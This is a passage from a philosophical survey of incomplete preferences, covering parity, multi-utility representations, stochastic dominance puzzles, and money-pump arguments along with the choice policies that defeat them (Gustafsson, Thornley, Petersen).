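In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and there is no obvious way to combine these respects into an overall verdict. The same difficulty arises in comparing a career in accounting with one in skydiving, or a duty to keep a promise with a duty not to cause unnecessary pain.

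Philosophers usually explain such cases in one of three ways. Epistemicists think that one option is better or the two are exactly equal, even if nobody can find out which. Incomparabilists, such as Joseph Raz, think that neither option is better and that they are not equal. According to the third view, which Chang associates with John Broome, "better than" is vague and hard cases are borderline, much as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

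Chang proposes a fourth explanation, that the two may be "on a par". Two things on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. She argues for this by imagining a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative, then improving the sculptor in small steps until he matches Michelangelo's standing. If no small step could make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is a vague word. The argument would then resemble the puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

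If an agent's preferences follow its judgements of value, completeness fails whether two options are incomparable or on a par. Chang cares about the difference because she thinks we can justify a choice only between comparable options. If hard cases are cases of parity, we may still be able to justify our choices in them.

An agent may believe that one career is better than another without knowing which. It can still have complete preferences if it assigns probabilities to the possibilities and averages the values. If the averages are equal, any sweetening of one career would make the agent prefer that career. An epistemicist can therefore accept that people fail the sweetening test while holding that a better reasoner would pass it.

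Gaps can also come from beliefs. Suppose a bet pays $10 if a certain candidate wins, and the agent can say only that the candidate's chance is between 30 and 50 per cent. The bet is worth between $3 and $5, so the agent may have no preference between it and $4 for certain. Adding 50 cents to either option would not change this. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) lists other reasons to drop completeness, including people's limited ability to make fine distinctions and disagreement within a group. If a committee prefers one plan to another only when every member does, its preferences will usually have gaps, even if each member's preferences are complete.

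### The case for comparability

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that no two things are incomparable in value. Their argument is about language, and covers words such as "flatter" and "sillier" as well as "better". They defend a principle they call Comparability, which is that if we can assess two things for some quality, one has at least as much of it as the other. The principle does not require the number five to be bluer or less blue than anything, because we can't assess numbers for blueness. It also does not require us to compare the length of a seminar with the length of Fifth Avenue, because "long" means something different in each case.

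The main support for Comparability comes from inferences that seem plainly valid. One principle behind them is that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Suppose that law and music are incomparable careers, and that law just meets some standard for a good career while music just falls short. The principle implies that law is better than music, which contradicts their being incomparable. Anyone who believes in incomparability must therefore reject the principle or explain why no standard can separate the two careers in this way. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) defends incomparability against the arguments that start from this principle.

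Even if Comparability is true of the word "better", an agent can have gaps in its preferences. One of two careers might be better even though the agent has no view about which. Dorr and colleagues also exclude terms with stipulated meanings from Comparability. Logicians, for example, sometimes use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", and many pairs of propositions are incomparable in that sense. So if a decision theorist stipulates that ≽ stands for a certain disposition to choose, Comparability does not show that ≽ is complete.

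The principle is harder to avoid if preferring one thing to another means liking it more, since Dorr and colleagues also apply the principle to "like at least as much". Dorr and colleagues would then have to say that the person with the egg and the album likes one of them more or likes them equally, and that the sweetening test shows only that the person is uncertain about their own feelings. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from Comparability, and acknowledge that opponents may treat these as extra reasons to reject it.

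### Several utility functions at once

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that people may be unable to decide which of two options they prefer. They suggested that utility would then have several dimensions, but did not develop the idea. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) was an early attempt to do without the axiom, which Aumann considered "perhaps the most questionable" of the utility axioms.

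Aumann looked for a single utility function that respects whatever preferences the agent has. If the agent prefers A to B, A has higher expected utility, and if it is indifferent, the two have equal expected utility. One of the original theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) published a correction with stronger assumptions. Even when such a function exists, these implications hold in only one direction. The function ranks every pair of options, including those between which the agent has a gap, so we cannot tell from it where the gaps are.

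A set of utility functions solves this problem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries are reflexive, transitive, independent and continuous if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when EUᵤ(L) ≥ EUᵤ(M) for every u in U.

Reflexivity means that the agent ranks every lottery at least as high as itself. Continuity here means that if two sequences of lotteries converge, and the agent weakly prefers each lottery in the first to its counterpart in the second, then it also weakly prefers the first sequence's limit to the second's. The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes and many infinite ones. If the agent's preferences are complete, one utility function is enough and the result reduces to ordinary expected utility.

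An agent strictly prefers L to M when every function ranks L at least as high as M and at least one ranks it higher. Suppose two functions, u₁ and u₂, represent an agent's preferences between two careers, law (A) and music (B). u₁ gives more weight to pay, and u₂ gives more weight to enjoyment. A+ is law with a slightly higher salary.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A+ | 3.1 | 1.1 |
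| B | 1 | 3 |

The two functions rank A and B differently, so the agent has a gap between them. Both rank A+ above A, so the agent prefers A+ to A. But they still rank A+ and B differently, so the agent also has a gap between A+ and B. If we kept raising both of A's scores equally, the agent would come to prefer A to B once each score had risen by 2, to 5 and 3.

Adding the two functions gives a single function of the kind Aumann wanted. It assigns 4 to A, 4.2 to A+ and 4 to B. It correctly ranks A+ above A, but also ranks A+ above B, although the agent has no such preference.

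More than one set of utility functions can represent an agent's preferences. Dubra and colleagues show that we can rescale any function in the set, add a constant to it, or include weighted averages of the functions already there without changing the preferences the set represents. An average can't reverse a preference on which all the original functions agree.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

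A set of utility functions describes what an agent prefers, but doesn't determine which option it will choose when the functions disagree. There are two common rules for making that choice.

- Maximality: choose any option such that the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it.
- E-admissibility: choose any option that has the highest expected utility according to at least one utility function in the set.

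With only A and B available, both rules allow either. The rules differ when there are three options, with scores (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The agent does not prefer (10, 0) to (4, 4), because u₂ ranks it lower, and does not prefer (0, 10) to (4, 4), because u₁ ranks it lower. So maximality allows (4, 4). E-admissibility rules it out, because (10, 0) is best according to u₁ and (0, 10) is best according to u₂. Nor is (4, 4) best on any weighted average of the two functions, since one of the first two options always scores at least 5. The numbers are the same as in the earlier example of Wald's theorem, with utility functions in place of states.

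If the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10), both functions rank the toss above (4, 4), so maximality rules out (4, 4) as well.

Averages do matter if the third option is (6, 6). Neither u₁ nor u₂ ranks it highest, but their equal-weighted average gives it 6 and the others 5, so whether it is E-admissible depends on whether the set includes averages. Adding averages doesn't change the agent's preferences, so it makes sense to include them all. Agents with the same preferences then have the same permissible choices.

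A drawback of maximality is that it lets an agent choose an option that is not best on any way of weighing pay against enjoyment. A defender can reply that an agent with a gap isn't bound to follow any particular weighing. E-admissibility rules out such choices, but an agent that follows it can't choose by comparing options in pairs. The agent may take (4, 4) when the only alternative is (10, 0) or when the only alternative is (0, 10), but not when both are available.

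### Hare's coin toss

Incomplete preferences can pose a problem even in a single choice when the outcome is uncertain. In Hare's opaque sweetening case, an agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has a gap between A and B that remains when either is improved. The agent must choose between two gambles on the same fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No sweetening | A | B |
| Flipped sweetening | B+ | A+ |

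An agent can take one of two closed boxes, whose contents depend on a coin toss. On heads, the left box contains the egg and the right box the album, and on tails they are swapped. We then add a dollar to the right box. Should the agent take the right box?

It seems that the agent should prefer the right box. Each box is equally likely to contain the egg or the album, and the right one also contains a dollar. This reasoning relies on the principle of stochastic dominance, which requires the agent to prefer a gamble that stochastically dominates another. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome X, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as X, and for some X it is more likely to. Both boxes give a one-half chance of something at least as good as A, but only the right box gives any chance of something at least as good as A+. The same is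 true of B and B+.

But if the coin has landed heads, the choice is between A and B+, and the agent has no preference. If it has landed tails, the choice is between B and A+, and the agent again has no preference. The agent knows in advance that it would have no preference if it could see inside the boxes, so it seems to have no reason to prefer one now. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call the principle behind this second argument Statewise Maximality. It says that if, in every state, an agent may rationally lack a preference for one gamble's outcome over the other's, it may also lack a preference for that gamble over the other. Miriam Schoenfield has defended a similar principle, as have Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield.

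An agent whose preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions must take the right box. If B+ scores (1.1, 3.1), the expected utilities are (2, 2) for the left box and (2.1, 2.1) for the right. Anyone who thinks the agent may take either box must therefore reject the multi-utility representation.

#### Deferring to a better-informed self

Francis and Gustafsson argue that this would be a mistake. They first question whether an agent should always copy the attitudes it would have with full information. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though it knows it will prefer one of them once it learns how the coin landed. So an agent can't simply adopt whatever attitude it knows it will have later, and anyone who thinks it should adopt a lack of preference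 must explain why that attitude is special.

They also reject the idea that states in which the agent prefers neither outcome should be ignored. An agent that ignored them when comparing gambles state by state would have circular preferences over these three gambles, where each state has probability 1/3.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

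The agent prefers G₁'s outcome to G₂'s in state 1 and has no preference between their outcomes in the other states. The same is true of G₂ and G₃ in state 2, and of G₃ and G₁ in state 3. Yet all three gambles offer the same chances of the same outcomes. Hedden finds a similar cycle in ethics, when philosophers say that one thing is better overall if it is better for someone and "not worse", rather than at least as good, for everyone else.

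A defender of Statewise Maximality can avoid this cycle, because that principle permits an agent to lack a preference but doesn't require it to. So Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for taking the dollar.

#### Swapping apples, oranges and poison

Their argument starts with outcomes that are easy to compare. An apple is better than poison in every respect, so it shouldn't matter to an agent whether it gets the apple on heads and poison on tails or the reverse. The same goes for an orange and poison. They then consider three equally likely states.

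| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | apple | orange | poison |
| Second gamble | poison | orange | apple |
| Third gamble | orange | poison | apple |
| Fourth gamble | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap between poison and one of the fruits. By the sure-thing principle, the agent can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome, so it should be indifferent to each swap. Transitivity then makes it indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. Both give poison in state 3, so the agent can ignore that state too. It must therefore be indifferent to swapping an apple in state 1 with an orange in state 2, even if it has a preferential gap between apples and oranges.

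For the boxes, this result implies that the agent is indifferent between a gamble that gives A on heads and B on tails, and one that gives B on heads and A on tails. It prefers the right box to the second gamble, because the right box is better whichever way the coin lands. So by transitivity it prefers the right box to the left one.

To resist this argument, someone who allows the agent to take either box must reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the claim about apples and poison, all of which are quite hard to deny. A defender of incomplete preferences can more easily accept that the agent should take the dollar. The drawback is that the agent then prefers one box even though it already knows that it will not prefer that box's contents to the other's.

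### Negative Dominance against Independence

Lederman presents a conflict that remains even if the agent takes the dollar. It involves Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent who prefers lottery L to lottery M must prefer some possible outcome of L to some possible outcome of M. An agent who takes Hare's right box satisfies this principle, since it prefers A+ to A. The principle is hardly controversial when preferences are complete, because if no outcome of L is better than any outcome of M, even the worst outcome of M is at least as good as the best outcome of L.

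Suppose someone likes apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. They are offered two trades: (4, −2), which gains them four apples and loses them two oranges, and (−2, 4), which loses them two apples and gains them four oranges. They have a preferential gap between each trade and staying as they are, (0, 0). A coin toss between the trades brings an average gain of one apple and one orange, which they would like. But whichever way the coin lands, they get a trade they do not prefer to (0, 0), so under Negative Dominance they cannot prefer the toss to (0, 0).

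Lederman derives the same preference from Independence, using averages only for gambles on a single fruit, so we can't simply blame the appeal to averages. Suppose the person regards an even chance of gaining or losing four apples as just as good as no change, and the same for oranges. The proof then runs as follows.

1. By Independence, a lottery with equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is as good as (0, 0).
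2. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), which has four more oranges, and (0, −4) with (4, −4), which has four more apples. By Independence, the person prefers the new lottery to (0, 0).
3. The new lottery includes equal chances of (0, 4) and (−4, 4). These differ only in apples, so the pair is as good as (−2, 4). Similarly, the pair (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
4. By Independence again, the new lottery is as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). So the person prefers this toss to (0, 0), which violates Negative Dominance.

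Lederman shows that much weaker assumptions lead to the same result. The person can be averse to risk in apples, for example, or willing to make some trades between the fruits, as long as there are gaps for trades in both directions. The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti have studied a stronger principle that limits where gaps can occur. But if someone has no exchange rate between apples and oranges, it would be odd for the gaps to appear only in trades of oranges for apples.

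Any agent that fits the multi-utility representation satisfies Independence, so it can violate Negative Dominance. In the career example, a coin toss between law and music has expected utilities of (2, 2). If a third career scores (1.9, 1.9), the agent prefers the toss to the third career but doesn't prefer either law or music to it.

Lederman responds by keeping Negative Dominance and giving up Independence. He constructs a consistent theory that does this and still satisfies stochastic dominance. In his view, averaging loses information about which gains and losses occur together. A coin toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) has the same average as the toss between the two trades, but it seems reasonable to prefer the first toss to the status quo without preferring the second.

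Francis and Gustafsson keep the sure-thing principle, a close relative of Independence, and reject Negative Dominance. They imagine a job that offers $160,000 a year and 35 days' holiday. The alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and holidays linearly would presumably prefer the first package. Yet they might have a preferential gap between that package and each possible result of the toss. Francis and Gustafsson think that such a person is just paying attention to the money and the days off, and that Negative Dominance gives too much weight to overall rankings of outcomes.

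Their example makes it easier to reject Negative Dominance, and a defender of incomplete preferences who does so can keep the multi-utility representation. A defender who follows Lederman loses that representation and also has to answer the separate arguments for Independence. On either approach, an agent need not end up with something it prefers less than what it gave up. After the toss between the trades, for example, the person has apples and oranges that they rank neither above nor below their original holdings. A supporter of completeness can point out that the conflict disappears if preferences have no gaps, but that solution requires everyone to have an exact exchange rate between apples and oranges, and between law and music.

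## Money pumps against incomplete preferences and how agents can avoid them

### The single-souring pump

Yudkowsky's proposed money pump exploits preferential gaps. The simplest pump of this kind, which Thornley traces to Chang, is the single-souring money pump.

Suppose someone owns a Fabergé egg (A) and has a preferential gap between it and a wedding album (B). The gap remains if either option is made a dollar or two worse. A dealer tells the owner in advance that there will be two offers.

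1. The owner may swap the egg for the album.
2. If they do, they may swap the album back for the egg and pay a $1 fee. They would then have the egg and be a dollar poorer (A−).

If we write ∥ for a preferential gap, the owner's preferences are A ≻ A−, A ∥ B and A− ∥ B.

At the second offer, the owner has no preference between keeping the album and buying back the egg, so they might do either. This means that at the first offer, they can't predict whether swapping will leave them with the album or with the egg less a dollar. But they don't prefer the egg to the album, so they seem to have no reason to refuse. If they accept both offers, they end up with the egg they started with and a dollar less.

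An indifferent owner would refuse the second offer, because they would prefer the album to the egg less a dollar.

The pump is non-forcing, because the owner's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. The owner can keep the egg, or swap once and keep the album, without acting against any preference. If they swap once, the dealer has only exchanged an album for an egg, which the dealer may not have wanted to do. Gustafsson therefore finds non-forcing pumps implausible as schemes for exploiting people, and looks for a pump that the agent cannot avoid.

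### Why Gustafsson thinks the first swap is irrational

The argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* has two stages. Gustafsson first argues that the owner would be irrational to accept the first offer, even if they would go on to keep the album. He then designs a longer series of offers in which this caution costs them money. The first stage relies on four principles.

- Unexploitability: if an agent knows all the offers in advance, it is irrational to pay for something it could have kept for free.
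- Rational Decomposition: if a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it is irrational, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences were already irrational.
- Decision-Tree Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
- Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. It may depend on what the agent expects to choose.

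Suppose the owner accepts both offers. By Unexploitability, the sequence of choices is irrational. (Gustafsson uses a slightly more general principle, which applies even if the owner didn't start with the egg.) If the owner's beliefs and preferences are rational, Rational Decomposition implies that one of the two choices was irrational. It wasn't the second, because by then the owner could get only the album or the egg less a dollar and preferred neither to the other, and by Decision-Tree Separability nothing else matters. So the first choice was irrational. By Future-Choice Independence, it would have been just as irrational if the owner had gone on to keep the album.

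Gustafsson calls the resulting rule Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. It applies when an agent can either take X now or move on to a choice between Y and X−, a slightly worse version of X. If the agent does not prefer Y to X−, it must take X.

He supports the verdict on the first choice by asking what the owner would regret. An owner who ends up with the egg less a dollar has a reason to regret giving up the egg, but no reason to regret the second choice, since they only turned down an album they did not prefer to what they got.

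Philosophers have challenged Rational Decomposition more directly than the other principles. In a counterexample that Gustafsson discusses, Wlodek Rabinowicz imagines an owner who is undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. Swapping the egg for the album is an improvement on the first ranking, and buying the egg back is an improvement on the second. Each trade therefore seems acceptable on its own, but together they leave the owner with A−, which is worse than A on both rankings.

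Gustafsson objects that the owner in this example treats each trade as if it were the only one. He also argues that a ban on a whole sequence is useless unless it steers the agent away from the sequence at some step. If the ban applies at the last step, that step is irrational, and Rational Decomposition is true after all.

This defence suggests another response for the owner. If buying the egg back is wrong because of what the owner gave up earlier, then Rational Decomposition holds but Decision-Tree Separability fails. The argument for Precaution then fails too, because it no longer follows that the first choice was the mistake.

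### The forcing pump

For the second stage, the dealer announces four offers. Accepting any of them ends the dealings, and an owner who refuses all four keeps the egg for free.

| Offer | What the dealer proposes | What the owner has if they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay $1 and the dealer leaves | The egg, less $1 (A−) |
| 2 | Pay $2 and the dealer leaves | The egg, less $2 (A−−) |
| 3 | Swap the egg for the album | The album (B) |
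| 4 | Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | The album, less $1 (B−) |

The pump works only if the agent's preferential gap between two options remains when either option is made slightly worse. Gustafsson assumes that if the gap remains after a small worsening of one option, it also remains after some small worsening of the other. The rationale is that whatever makes the options hard to compare should still do so after a small loss to either one.

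An owner who follows Precaution can then reason backwards.

- At offer 4, they have a gap between the egg and the album less a dollar, so they might choose either.
- At offer 3, they can take the album for free or move on to offer 4, where they might end up with the album less a dollar. They don't prefer the egg to that, so Precaution requires them to take the album.
- At offer 2, they can pay $2 and keep the egg, or refuse and end up with the album. They have a gap between these, so they might do either.
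- At offer 1, they can pay $1 and keep the egg, or move on and perhaps pay $2. The only other result of moving on is the album, which they don't prefer to the egg less $2. Precaution requires them to pay $1.

The owner pays the dealer to go away, although they could have refused four times and lost nothing. Gustafsson blames the owner's preferences, not the payment, which is reasonable for someone who has those preferences and accepts his principles. If small differences in money don't change the preferences, the dealer can also add more rounds at the start and demand a ruinous sum at the first offer.

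Backward induction often assumes that an agent will trust itself to be rational even after choosing irrationally, which is a well-known weakness. Gustafsson's argument avoids this assumption. Suppose the owner could reach all four offers without an irrational choice. They would trust the reasoning about offer 4, and Precaution would make it irrational to refuse offer 3, so they could not have reached offer 4 rationally. Suppose instead that they could rationally reach offer 3 but not offer 4. They would accept offer 3, and Precaution would make it irrational to refuse offer 1, so they could not have reached offer 3 rationally. Finally, if they could rationally reach offer 2 but not offer 3, they would have to pay $2 at offer 2, so refusing to pay $1 at the start would again be irrational.

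A more promising objection is that the owner may know how they break ties. Suppose they are certain that they would keep the album at the second offer of the original pump. They could then safely accept the first offer, so they would not need the protection of Precaution. Gustafsson replies that his argument for Precaution makes no assumption about what the owner expects. The objection would succeed only if it were irrational for the owner to break their tie-breaking rule at the second offer, and Decision-Tree Separability rules that out. So the case for a forcing pump depends heavily on whether an agent may take account of options it can no longer reach.

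### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences should never choose an option if it strictly prefers one that it has already turned down.

In the single-souring pump, an owner with this policy can either keep the egg or swap it for the album and keep the album. They will not buy the egg back for a dollar after swapping it. Refusing does not go against their preferences, since they don't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

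The policy also defeats the four-offer pump, as working backwards shows. An owner who reaches offer 4 has turned down the free album, so they will not pay a dollar for it, and they keep the egg. At offer 3 they therefore choose between the album and the egg, both free. At offer 2 they have already refused to pay $1, so they will not pay $2. At offer 1 the policy rules out neither choice, because they have not yet turned anything down. But they can foresee that refusing will leave them with either the egg or the album, without paying anything. Neither is worse than the egg less a dollar, and the egg is better.

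Gustafsson offers a more general version of Precaution, under which an agent must not choose an option that has a possible downside and no possible upside compared with another. This rule forbids the owner from paying at offer 1. The general precautionary idea makes the owner lose money only if they also ignore what they have turned down.

#### The proof

A policy that bans some options might seem likely to force an agent to act against its preferences sooner or later. Thornley proves that this never happens, given three assumptions:

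- the agent's strict preferences are transitive;
- the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered;
- the agent can use backward induction, so it can predict its later choices and take them into account.

Suppose an agent can keep A or move on to a choice between B and C. If B and C were both worse than A, the agent would foresee this and keep A. So if it moves on, at least one of them is not worse than A.

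Now suppose the policy made the agent act against a preference. For example, suppose B is worse than A, so the policy tells the agent to choose C, but the agent prefers B to C. Since the agent prefers A to B and B to C, by transitivity it prefers A to C. Then both B and C are worse than A, which contradicts what we have just shown.

The reasoning extends to any finite number of options. Suppose X is still available and is not worse than anything the agent has turned down. If the agent prefers another available option Y to X, then Y is not worse than anything it has turned down either. If Y were worse than some rejected Z, then by transitivity X would be too. The agent can therefore keep moving to better options until it finds one that no available option is better than, and the policy permits that option.

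Thornley concludes that an agent with incomplete preferences has good reasons to adopt the policy, because it blocks every money pump for completeness and never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Thornley's policy is one answer to the question of how an agent should make a series of decisions. Decision theorists distinguish several approaches.

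- A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it will ever make.
- A naive agent looks at all the plans open to it, picks one of the best, and takes the first step. It repeats this at every later choice, and it does not ask in advance whether it will stick to the plan.
- A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and picks the best option given those predictions. It does this by backward induction.
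- A resolute agent picks one of the best plans at the start and carries it out, even if a later choice, taken alone, would go otherwise.

A naive owner of the egg will not plan to accept both offers, because they would end up with the egg and a dollar less. They may plan to swap once and keep the album. But at the second offer they plan again, and since they can no longer keep the egg for free, they may buy it back. A sophisticated owner can't be sure what they will choose at the second offer, because backward induction can't predict a choice between two options when the owner prefers neither. A resolute owner follows their original plan, so they either keep the egg or swap once and keep the album.

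Resoluteness requires much less of the egg's owner than of someone with cyclic preferences, such as the job candidate. In the rearranged series of offers, which exploits even a candidate with foresight, the candidate can pay at once, take contract B at the next step, or choose between C and the original contract A at the end. To keep A without paying, they would have to refuse C even though they prefer it to A. The egg's owner only has to follow an earlier decision when their preferences leave a choice open, so they never have to refuse something they prefer.

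### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves results that cover chance events between choices, which Thornley's proof does not cover. He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works against it, opportunistic if no non-forcing pump does, and invulnerable if it is both.

Petersen starts from a rule that the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposed for single choices. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, removes everything that maximality removes, along with any option that ties with a beaten one. Formally, an agent may choose X from a set S if and only if

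there are no Y and Z in S such that X ≈ Z and Y ≻ Z,

where X ≈ Z means that X is Z itself or that a chain of indifferences within S connects the two.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and has a preferential gap between A and C. When all three are available, Maximality allows A or C, but Strong Maximality rules out C because the agent is indifferent between C and B and prefers A to B. The two rules can differ only when preferences are not transitive, as here. Petersen uses the stricter rule because his results don't require transitivity, only the weaker condition that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

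Strong Maximality does not protect the owner of the egg. Offered the egg, the album and the egg less a dollar all at once, the owner may choose the egg or the album. At the second offer, when the egg is no longer available, the rule also allows the egg less a dollar. Bradley describes this pattern as a failure of Set Expansion, the condition that if an agent may choose either of two options from a set, and may still choose one of them after more options are added, then it may still choose the other. Bradley thinks this condition should fail when preferences are incomplete, since an agent can prefer a new option to one of the two without preferring it to the other.

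Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), adds a condition about the past. If no chance events are involved, we can write it as follows. Let P(n) be the set of plans available at point n. The agent may follow a plan p in P(n) if and only if

(a) p is strongly maximal in P(n), and

(b) no plan q that was available at an earlier point satisfies q ≻ p.

At the second offer, buying back the egg meets condition (a) but not condition (b), because the owner could have kept the egg for free earlier. The agent uses condition (b) only to choose among plans that condition (a) already allows, so following it never requires acting against a preference.

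#### Results under certainty

A naive agent that follows DSM is invulnerable if there are no chance events and it knows the whole series of choices. Petersen proves this by showing that the agent's judgements remain consistent over time. A plan that it finds acceptable now will stay acceptable, and any plan that it accepts later would have been acceptable to it earlier. So the outcomes that the agent might reach are exactly the strongly maximal ones among all the outcomes in the series. For the four-offer pump, these are the egg and the album, both free.

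Sophisticated agents need an extra procedure, because ordinary backward induction gives no prediction when an agent has a tie or a preferential gap between the options at a later choice. Petersen adopts a procedure that Rabinowicz proposed. The agent splits the problem into versions, each assuming that it will make a particular choice at that point, then solves each version and picks its favourite solution.

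With ordinary Strong Maximality, this procedure does not guarantee that the agent avoids non-forcing pumps. Petersen says this is because Strong Maximality violates Set Expansion and backward induction compares only the options at one point in the series. These problems combine at the second offer for the egg, where the agent compares only the two remaining options and finds both acceptable, although one is worse than something it gave up. With DSM instead, the agent always reaches one of the best outcomes of the whole series.

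#### Results under uncertainty

When chance events can occur, a plan has to specify what the agent will do in each case, and the agent compares plans as lotteries. Suppose the dealer tosses a fair coin, makes the original two offers if it lands heads, and leaves if it lands tails. Two utility functions represent the owner's preferences. The first assigns 3 to the egg, 1 to the album, and 2.9 to the egg less a dollar. The second assigns them 1, 3, and 0.9.

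| Plan if the coin lands heads | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the egg | 3 | 1 |
| Swap once | 2 | 2 |
| Swap and buy back | 2.95 | 0.95 |

Both functions rank keeping the egg above swapping it and buying it back. Suppose the coin lands heads and the owner swaps. The two functions now differ on whether buying the egg back is better, so the owner's preferences allow buying it back. DSM rules this out because the plan that included this step was already worse than another plan.

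Petersen proves that a naive agent with DSM is invulnerable in such cases, as long as the probability of each event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This condition can fail if, for example, someone predicts the agent's plan and acts on the prediction. A sophisticated agent that uses DSM and splitting does not need the condition. Petersen omits the formal derivation for resolute agents, since by definition they never carry out a plan that was inferior at the start.

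Petersen also proves that even a myopic agent is unexploitable under certainty if it follows Strong Maximality. This seems to contradict Gustafsson's forcing pump only because Petersen and Gustafsson mean different things by "forcing". Petersen counts a pump as forcing only if the agent's preferences compel each step, while Gustafsson's four-offer pump also relies on Precaution. A myopic owner would refuse to pay at the first offer because they prefer the egg to the egg less a dollar. They might still refuse the free album at offer 3 and then pay a dollar for it at offer 4, but their preferences wouldn't compel them to.

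### May a choice depend on the past?

Thornley's policy and DSM both violate Decision-Tree Separability. At the second offer, both require the owner to keep the album because of an egg that was available for free earlier but no longer is.

Gustafsson regards this as a version of the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of letting losses that can't be undone affect a decision. He accepts that earlier choices can change what an option is worth. For example, someone who has just eaten has less reason to want a meal. But he thinks an option's value can't depend on what the agent could have chosen earlier and did not.

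The owner might reply that having the egg less a dollar is a different and worse outcome if they could have kept the egg for free. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires indifference between the two outcomes, in which case his rule about relabelling blocks this reply. He also rejects the proposal that the owner should assume their earlier choice was rational and refuse to buy back the egg in order to make that assumption true. He asks why the owner should care, once the egg is gone, whether their first choice was rational.

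Thornley's owner can regard the egg less a dollar exactly as they did before and still have no preference between it and the album. The sunk-cost fallacy usually leads people to choose a worse option, such as finishing a bad meal because they have paid for it, but the owner who keeps the album gives up nothing they prefer to it.

Gustafsson can insist that the owner has no reason, at that moment, to favour the album. That is true as far as their preferences go, but they also have no reason to favour the egg less a dollar, and they need some way to decide. A rule that guarantees they never pay for what they could have kept seems at least as sensible as tossing a coin. This defends the rule as permissible but does not show that rationality requires it.

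In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz similarly argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, though he accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent. He suggests that the rationality of actions concerns each choice, not the whole series. On this view, an agent that is exploited through a series of acceptable choices need not be irrational, so its losses would not show that its preferences are defective.

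### Limited memory

The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a simpler objection, that the agent could just look at the whole series of offers and choose the best result. This objection is fair against the simplest pumps, as Gustafsson accepts. His later pumps allow the agent to see every offer in advance and remember every past choice, but under Decision-Tree Separability the agent may not count its memory of a lost option as a reason for its choice.

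Some agents, however, do forget their earlier trades. Suppose an owner keeps no record of past trades and tosses a fair coin whenever they have a gap. When the owner holds the egg, the dealer offers to swap it for the album for free. When the owner holds the album, the dealer offers to swap it back for a dollar. If the dealer keeps making these offers, the owner holds each item about half the time and accepts half the offers. They therefore pay a dollar for every four offers on average, whereas an owner with Thornley's policy would never pay.

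Caution can't always protect an agent that forgets the options it has passed up. In a pump that Gustafsson attributes to the economist Peter Hammond, the agent must first choose between two branches. One leads to a choice between A− and B, and the other to a choice between A and B−. Each branch includes a slightly worse version of an option on the other, so neither first step is safe. An agent that forgets the other branch and makes its second choice by tossing a coin has an even chance of choosing the worse version.

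An agent without memory could protect itself by using one fixed ranking wherever its preferences have gaps, for instance by always choosing the album over any version of the egg. It would then behave like an agent with complete preferences, at least in these choices. To stay free to choose either item without losing anything, the agent has to remember something, such as the options it has turned down or its plan.

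### Trades nobody foresaw

The assumption that the agent knows every trade in advance is unrealistic for both people and machines. But Thornley argues that if an agent follows a dominated strategy because a trade took it by surprise, we can blame its ignorance rather than its preferences. Gustafsson also requires his own money pumps to work on agents that know the trades in advance.

The policy often works without foresight. Suppose the owner swaps the egg for the album, not knowing that the dealer will then offer to sell the egg back for a dollar. When the offer comes, the owner remembers what they gave up and declines. But without foresight, an agent may reach a point where every remaining option is worse than something it turned down, and then it can't follow the policy.

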